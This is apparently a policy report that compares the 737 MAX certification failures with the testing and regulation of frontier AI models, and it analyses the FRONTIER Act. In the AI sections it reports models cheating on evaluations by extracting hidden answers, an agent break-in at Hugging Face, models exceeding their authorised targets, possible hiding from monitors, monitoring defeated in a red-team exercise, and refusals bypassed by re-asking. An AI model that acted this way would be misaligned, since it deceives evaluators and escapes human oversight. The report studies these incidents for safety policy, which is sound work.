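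MCAS on the MAX could act repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had already built a safer version for an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, had limited power, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. In June 2013, Boeing employees wrote that they were worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed to this description. The House committee accepted that the description was technically accurate, but found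 that it hid how new MCAS was to commercial aircraft.

On March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS that could work at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 before. A few hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not establish whether Forkner did, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

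The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told investigators that they did not (AIN 2020). Boeing says it told the FAA about the change many times and that FAA staff saw the new version on test flights. These accounts are compatible, because the information reached separate groups who never put it together. None of the 88 papers the FAA wrote on particular issues with the MAX was specifically about MCAS.

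Delegation made this worse. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The agency at first kept the review of MCAS for itself but handed final approval to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes, and that Boeing did not flag MCAS as one.

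Boeing had two warnings about MCAS that it didn't pass on to the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to report the test. In December 2015 a Boeing employee acting for the FAA asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, but no one raised the question outside the company.

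Accounts differ on how far Boeing broke the rules. A draft FAA review in February 2019 found no violation in the MCAS certification. The Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, although the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. But in a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials responsible for pilot training.

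Even on the view kinder to Boeing, everyone followed the process and the FAA still certified a dangerous aircraft. The FAA already had the legal power to examine MCAS more closely, but it needed facts about the software to know that it should, and Boeing had no general duty to volunteer them. The House report came from Democratic staff, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the inspector general's findings on this central point are close to the Democrats'.

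### Two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An extra pilot in the cockpit recognised the movement of the stabiliser and told the crew which switches would cut its power. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

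The FAA did not ground the MAX. Eight days after the crash, it ordered operators to remind pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, while Boeing worked on new software. In December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the fleet might have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people.

That estimate is a weaker reason to stop flying than it sounds, because it assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft when fewer than 400 were in service. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so by its own figures a second crash before then was unlikely. The weak point in those figures was the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. The agency had no good evidence for this and did not have Boeing's 2012 test result. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months between the Lion Air crash and the next one.

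On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight out of Addis Ababa. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

### The last regulator to act

China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX by March 12. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump that day to defend the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for grounding the plane.

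Canada grounded the MAX the next morning. Boeing then showed Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, how closely the two flight paths matched. Investigators had also found a part from the wing flaps at the crash site, in a position that would have allowed MCAS to activate. Bahrami told the House committee that he walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet." Trump announced the decision at the White House that afternoon, shortly before the FAA published it at 3 pm.

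After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, other regulators grounded the plane on suspicion, while the FAA waited three days for data. No one died because of the delay, but it damaged the agency's reputation abroad. The FAA had done far more harm by keeping the MAX flying for more than four months after the first crash. Boeing also supplied much of the evidence that persuaded the FAA to ground the plane, so the agency depended on the company for the grounding as well as the certificate.

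### How an emergency order works

Under the U.S. Code, the FAA's administrator may issue an order immediately and without notice when "of the opinion" that a safety emergency in air commerce requires immediate action. This is a low threshold, and the wording leaves the administrator plenty of room for judgement. The Code also requires the FAA to begin a proceeding immediately.

The process for challenging the order depends on its target. In an ordinary case against a pilot, airline or manufacturer, the FAA first lets the certificate holder answer the charges, and the holder can generally keep operating while an appeal is pending. In an emergency, the FAA can suspend the certificate before hearing from the holder, but must still give its reasons. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent body that may change or reverse the order.

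A holder who appeals has two days to dispute whether an emergency exists, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency*. The Board must rule on that petition within five days and normally decide the whole appeal within 60. The losing side can take the case to a federal appeals court.

An FAA order that grounds an aircraft model applies to everyone who flies it, so a challenger files directly with an appeals court, within 60 days. The court can suspend the order, but it accepts the FAA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Congress put much tighter limits on challenges to the export letter that took Anthropic's AI models offline.

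Most emergency orders are far narrower than a grounding. GAO found that nearly 60 per cent of those in fiscal years 1990 to 1997 concerned pilots' licences or medical certificates, and that over three-quarters of the cases ended in suspension or revocation. In 2001 the FAA issued one against a Pennsylvania man who had repeatedly flown a small aircraft unlawfully, the day before an air show he had advertised on his land with a "candy drop for children". The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order.

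### Twenty months on the ground

Boeing expected a quick software repair, but the MAX stayed grounded for 20 months, until November 18, 2020. According to the FAA (2022), the main faults in MCAS were that it relied on a single sensor, issued repeated commands and had too much power over the stabiliser. The new software compares readings from both sensors, normally acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid.

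Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under Republican control, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests during the review. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which earlier assumptions had gotten wrong.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It dealt directly with the gap in knowledge:

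- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.
- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and managers may not interfere with their work.
- Employees of manufacturers who report safety violations have legal protection from retaliation.

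Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, which was probably sensible because the agency still lacked the staff to do that work itself. Requiring companies to disclose information is a cheaper remedy, but it works only if the company recognises which information matters. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still listed as open, including one to update the rule for new versions of old designs.

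The act also barred the FAA from certifying, after a December 2022 deadline, any airliner without the modern warning system missing from the MAX. Two more versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were still awaiting certification as the deadline approached. Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing added other safety features to the whole MAX family, including a better way to measure the aircraft's angle to the air. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) reported that the FAA approved the MAX 10 on October 20, 2026, after what the agency called extensive safety reviews. Congress can thus relax its own standard when a large employer is about to miss it, though this time it did so publicly and imposed conditions on Boeing.

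### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died, partly because the seat next to the hole was empty. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the plug to repair rivets and put it back without its four retaining bolts, leaving no record of the work.

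The design was sound, so the failure was in manufacturing. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same type of plug until airlines had inspected them. The first returned to service about three weeks later. The FAA then limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. No statute sets such a limit, but the FAA could impose it because Boeing needs the agency's approval to manufacture.

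The FAA has since eased the limits in steps. The cap rose to 42 planes a month in 2025, and in May 2026 the agency supported an increase to 47. The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, and the agency found that the quality was comparable. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the agency returned the full power in July 2026. The comparison gave the FAA evidence for trusting Boeing again, although it tested production and not whether Boeing would be honest in a future design review.

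Boeing has been testing a production rate of 47 aircraft per month and is cautious about going to 52, according to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that in November 2026 Boeing cleared a regulatory hurdle for a new production line, but it still needs to complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from that line.

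### Why someone else investigates

An agency that certified an aircraft has a reason to blame the pilots if the aircraft crashes. Congress recognised this conflict of interest in 1938, and a later crash showed the harm it could do. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Canada, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB, then part of the Department of Transportation, recommended changes to the door. The FAA's head settled for a "gentlemen's agreement" in which the manufacturer would ask airlines to make repairs voluntarily. In March 1974 the same type of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died, the same number as in the two MAX crashes combined.

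Later that year, Congress passed a statute making the NTSB fully independent of the department. The president appoints the Board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Board can't ground an aircraft or write a regulation. It investigates, publishes its findings and makes recommendations, and the department must reply within 90 days. Because the Board doesn't set the rules, it can criticise them freely. In its report on the door plug, it blamed Boeing's training and supervision and found that the FAA's oversight had been ineffective. The Board's independence from the White House is less secure. Trump dismissed a member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

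The law also encourages people to report mistakes before anyone is hurt. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

The FAA started a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Its analysts remove identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, unless they involve accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, a pilot who reported it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty.

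In November 2018, between the two MAX crashes, an American captain reported through the system that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". NASA could pass on the warning, but only the FAA could act on it.

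## Can AI models be tested well enough for a legal standard?

Today's tests are good enough for a law that makes developers run them, publish the results and add safeguards when a model looks dangerous, but not for one that bars companies from releasing models that fail. Such a ban needs tests that give the same result whichever assessor runs them, and tests of hacking skill come closest. For biological weapons, automated AI research and loss of control, experts still disagree about what to measure or how to read the results.

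Khan (*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026) reviews OpenAI's proposal for a federal law line by line and finds that none of these risks has an agreed evaluation method. Khan thinks loss of control and AI that improves itself are the furthest from having one.

### Cyberattacks

A tester can give a model a real software flaw and see whether it writes a working attack. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), did this with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Kimi never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so with an average of 20 of the 41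 flaws.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the most reliable finished six or seven times in ten.

These gaps are large, and another competent team would probably rank the models in the same order. It is harder to tell from the scores how dangerous the models are. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing the attack shows that a model can break into a small, badly protected company, but not that it can break into a well-defended one such as a bank.

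Assessors can also disagree about how far the same model trails the frontier. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, about eight months behind overall. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it five months behind on narrow hacking tasks. Both figures could be right, since they measure different things. But a statute covering any model "within six months of the frontier" would cover DeepSeek V4 Pro only by AISI's estimate.

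A bigger problem for legislators is that tests soon become too easy for new models. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then revised that to 4.7 months in February. Two models then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. On ExploitBench, OpenAI reported 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Once a model gets full marks, the test can't measure how much more it can do. OpenAI built a new version from flaws found between June and August 2026, partly because models may have seen the older flaws in training. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Congress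 therefore shouldn't write a particular test into a statute, and would have to let an agency replace the test several times a year.

Someone also has to read the transcripts to check how the model solved each task. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three tasks in a public hacking test by finding the answers online.

### Biological weapons

Testers can let a model attempt a real break-in on a practice network, but they can't responsibly let someone make a dangerous pathogen to see whether a model helps. They use substitutes instead, such as exam questions about laboratory problems or trials in which novices work with harmless organisms. A model that scores well on the exam may still be of little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Testers also learn little from a trial with novices about what a trained microbiologist could do with the same model.

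These substitutes are better at clearing weak models than at judging strong ones. Assessors can agree that a model adds little danger if it fails every exam, but if it passes them all, they have to guess how much of the remaining difficulty lies in practical skill. The threshold is also hard to set because, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, the abilities that speed up drug discovery could make it cheaper to develop dangerous viruses. A low threshold for biological knowledge would catch the models that medical researchers most want.

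### Automated AI research

The worry is that models will take over the work of building better models, and that progress will become too fast for anyone to check. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, has the best-known measure of this progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50 per cent.

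This worked fairly well while models failed often. In November 2025 METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and could call it a low-risk step. By early 2026 the range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

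| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded from OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion was probably sound, but a company denied permission to sell on evidence like this would have a good case in court. Tests of Anthropic's strongest model had a similar gap. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

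METR then tried studying a whole company, spending 11 weeks on internal data from Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models.

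In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its own early warning threshold. Both organizations were careful and had much the same evidence, but if the threshold had been a legal one, they would have been arguing about it before a judge.

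Randomized experiments may help. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave researchers either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 for the same eight-hour job of making a training program run faster. Those with Fable matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours. Like a drug trial, the pilot had a comparison group and a clear outcome, but it covered only one task, and the result was easy to measure. METR's November tests also included work that takes judgment, such as designing a new evaluation, where the score is a human opinion. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

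### Loss of control

Early in 2026 METR examined the models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence, including benchmarks, private incident reports and the work of a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring software. The researcher succeeded with modest effort, but monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

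This is probably the most useful kind of evidence on loss of control, but it doesn't produce a score, and another team could weigh the same incidents differently.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra would pass any legal standard based on that test. But METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried about later models, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, which makes any measurement of their behaviour less reliable. The test alone therefore can't establish that Astra really improved.

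### How hard the testers try

A capability test shows the least a model can do, because a more determined team may get more out of it. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models it tested, because it didn't tune its methods to them. Each run on the simulated network had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. At advertised prices, that many tokens cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a criminal gang could spend much more.

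Regulators could set the tools, the budget and the number of attempts for a test so that scores from different laboratories could be compared. That would be fairer to developers, but the test still wouldn't reliably show what an attacker who exceeded the budget could do.

Safeguards are harder to certify because no number of failed jailbreak attempts proves that a safeguard can't be broken, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. A regulator could reasonably ask how much expert effort a successful jailbreak took and what the attacker gained.

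### Who would do the testing?

METR says it takes no money from AI companies. It relies on donations, a small contract with the European AI Office and large amounts of free model access from developers. Its time-horizon evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, and in May its public list had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

METR's access depends on the developers' goodwill. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat its Sol evaluation as formal oversight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions, but readers can't check METR's reasoning.

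Anthropic (2026), an interested party, admits that a mature independent evaluation industry doesn't yet exist. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers hire the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that government could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, paid from a common fund. These are sensible protections against the pressure that Boeing's employees felt when they acted for the FAA, but they don't increase the number of people who can do the work.

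Khan questions whether a private testing industry is necessary. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the tests themselves, with access to classified information that only government holds. Khan expects specialist salaries to limit this work more than computing power. Government testers would be independent of the companies but not of politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

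### Where the comparison with medicines and aircraft breaks down

Drug reviewers weigh a pill's benefits and risks for people with a stated condition, but an AI model has no single use to weigh. The same skill can help an attacker or a hospital's security team find a flaw, which is why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants developers to count the benefits to defenders in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Aviation is a better guide because certifiers work from a list of catastrophic failures, and a law could use the four risks in the same way. However, nobody can estimate how often someone will misuse a model, although engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part will fail.

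Unlike a pill, an AI system can also change after approval. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards within weeks of launch, and a customer can make an unchanged model more capable by giving it better tools. Aircraft makers alter designs too, and the 737 MAX showed the danger when Boeing strengthened its MCAS flight-control software without key certification engineers knowing. A law would need to define which changes require a new test, and make developers report the others.

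Harm from medicines often builds slowly. Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before Merck withdrew it. A cyberattack can do its damage in hours, so monitoring AI models after release offers less protection. However, a developer can switch off a hosted model much faster than Merck could recall Vioxx from pharmacies.

The comparison with drug approval is weakest before release. A new drug does no harm in storage, but a new model may do its most dangerous work inside the company that built it, as the Hugging Face break-in suggests. Requiring approval only at public release would come too late for much of the risk from automated research and loss of control. A closer parallel in drug law is the clinical hold, which can stop a trial before the first volunteer takes a dose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) favours periodic outside assessment of how every frontier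 company uses AI internally, which would not depend on a launch date.

### Ten months against five

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2 in November. The FDA aims to finish a standard drug review within ten months of accepting the application, or about 12 months from submission. If Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 to such a review on June 9, it could have expected an answer around June 2027, seven months after Fable 5.2 was ready. Even an eight-month priority review would have ended after Fable 5.2 was ready.

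Reviews can overlap, so this wouldn't stop new versions from appearing, but the public would get them about a year late. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, the agency would be reviewing four or five versions from that company alone at any one time.

Meanwhile, AISI found leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking. If a year-long gate held back hosted American models, attackers might get similar skills from open ones before it lifted. Defenders would then lose their head start, unless the law gave them early access. (AISI cautions that open models may not match the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule.)

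Evaluators now work much faster than drug reviewers. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its observations on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the summary came out with the model. A review of four to six weeks looks feasible. An 11-week study like Anthropic's would take up the whole time between versions.

People who want slower releases can fairly answer that the interval is a commercial choice that the law needn't respect. METR wanted more time, tests and information for Mythos 5. But drug reviewers spend their months checking data from years of trials, and no comparable data exists for a new model. Ten months of waiting would therefore probably improve safety less than six weeks of good access and a larger staff.

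### Should a developer need approval at all?

The argument for requiring approval starts from incentives, since a developer keeps the profit from an early release while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. Hashim, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, argues that no frontier developer should make the final decision about its own model. Khan points out that paying damages after a catastrophe does not undo it. Requiring approval can also produce the missing evidence. Drug companies run expensive controlled trials because they can't sell without them, and AI developers might pay for much better tests if their revenue depended on the results.

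Opponents can reply that approval works only when officials know what to ask for. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track for the role people expect them to play. Without a reliable test, a licensing office would have to improvise, which would bring back much of the discretion of June 2026, this time authorised by statute. Drug trials also differ statistically from AI tests, because patients in a trial resemble the people who will later take the drug, so their results help predict what will happen to others. An attacker looks for the one request that works, and a model's average behaviour doesn't predict whether one exists. Khan adds that the cost of mandatory tests could keep start-ups out of the market.

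Supporters of a legal standard can point to drug law. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938 and of effectiveness only in 1962, so an approval requirement can start with crude tests and improve. A simple toxicity test would have kept the sulfanilamide elixir off the market, and a simple review today could block the release of a model whose safeguards testers can defeat in an afternoon.

The supporters have the better argument about who should decide, but the opponents have the better argument about what officials can currently measure. Congress could act on both arguments by giving an authority the power to stop a model on specific evidence of danger, without requiring developers to prove that every model is safe.

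### Models that nobody can recall

Published weights leave much less room for error, because the developer can't recall them or repair their safeguards. Those safeguards may be weak to begin with. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Testers may have only days before a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. CAISI and AISI published their results on July 23, after running only a selection of their tests. They could use the results to warn defenders, but neither government had the power to delay a Chinese company's release.

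A hosted model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released with filters and checks on users. An American open model can't rely on those protections, so the only reliable safeguard is to keep its weights private. For open models, a threshold would therefore act as a ban on publication, so Congress should want stronger evidence before imposing one. Among other benefits, open models offer privacy and allow safety research that needs access to the weights. But when the evidence is strong, waiting for actual harm makes less sense for open models than for any other kind of release.

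### What a law could require now

**Disclosure** rules can work without agreement on what a test score means. Khan considers disclosure the provision closest to ready, because companies already publish safety frameworks and test reports. Disclosure also lets outsiders find weak reasoning. For example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Because developers redact so much, a regulator should get the full reports.

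**A required testing process** is also feasible. A court can check how long an outside team had to test a model, whether it could switch the safeguards off, and whether the developer answered its questions, even though assessors may disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The process can still miss a danger, as the tests of the Boeing 787's batteries did.

**A capability threshold that triggers safeguards** is reasonable for hacking, provided an agency can update the test and sets the threshold low enough to allow for error. A hosted model wrongly placed above it would get stricter filters or a slower launch, which is a tolerable mistake. For biology, safeguards would have to apply when assessors can't rule out that a model would seriously help an attacker. For automated research, a result that ranges from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how cheating is scored can prompt a closer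 investigation, but it can't determine whether a legal duty applies.

**A pass mark** would require more precision than today's tests can offer for any of the four risks. METR (2026) warns that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best, and a pass mark would depend on differences of that size. The tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous. When a model completes a network attack seven times in ten and testers can easily bypass its safeguards, different assessors should be able to repeat the result, and an official would have solid evidence to cite in an order.

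## What would the FRONTIER Act require?

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers of the largest AI models to disclose what they know about catastrophic risks. The biggest companies would also have to give a licensed outside reviewer access. Developers would not need permission to release a model, but the commerce secretary could suspend one for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement that it met the bill's threshold for danger, and for longer after a written finding. If the bill had been law in June 2026, the government would have had to give Anthropic reasons for its order and explain how to get it lifted. The government could probably still have taken the models offline, and no court could have considered whether the danger met the legal threshold before the models came back online.

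### How a broad draft became a narrower bill

In early June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call (2026), they wanted comments before formally introducing it. Its 45 sections went well beyond frontier models, covering school lessons on AI and labour market data. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed but opposed passing it as written, mainly because it would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years.

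About a week after the draft came out, Commerce took Anthropic's models offline. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more members from each party, introduced the frontier part of the draft as H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. The bill drops the draft's funding for CAISI and its whistleblower protections, and adds a power to suspend models.

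The House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no further action by September 9. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By late November, committees were fighting over which should lead, according to Faisal's *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (2026).

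Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a later revision of the bill no longer displaces stronger state laws. They credit the revision to Trahan, while Faisal credits both sponsors. Who was responsible matters because Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state laws, and the revision gives up much of what he had negotiated for. Neither version had become law as of early December. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. The July text sets out the duties in full, though the revision may have changed some of them.

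### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into levels by computing power, revenue and spending. The revenue and spending tests cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates. Developers at each level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
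| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register; report every three months on risks from internal use |
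| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

The lowest level has no revenue test, so it would cover a rich start-up that sells almost nothing, but such a company would escape most of the duties. Moving up a level takes both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing would stay at the lowest level. If it also kept its models to itself, it would have to report only incidents, because transparency reports are required only when a model is deployed to someone outside the company.

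The official running the system could raise the thresholds but never lower them. Sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies that the law would not later be extended to them. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a future model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could be as dangerous as today's largest. The official could not extend the law to cover it.

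**Transparency reports** describe a model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of the developer's tests for catastrophic risk. The developer can publish the report when it releases the model. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If it gives a model to selected partners in confidence for security reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos, it can send the report only to the under secretary until it releases the model more widely.

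**Critical safety incidents** come in four kinds. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, a catastrophic risk causes harm, the developer loses control of a model, or a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The 72 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether a model that escapes its test environment counts if engineers can still switch it off.

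**The safety framework** would have to explain how the developer sets risk thresholds, tests models against them and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The under secretary would write minimum requirements. The developer would also have to follow its own framework, making its published promises legally binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It could still weaken a promise, provided it published a justification within 30 days of any significant change.

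The annual audit checks whether a developer followed its framework. The independent verification organization judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. It must report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the company at the same time, and its review covers internal use as well as released models. The company must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. METR had no comparable legal right when it examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

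"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The standard is sensible, but the bill offers no method for weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death, so two competent reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

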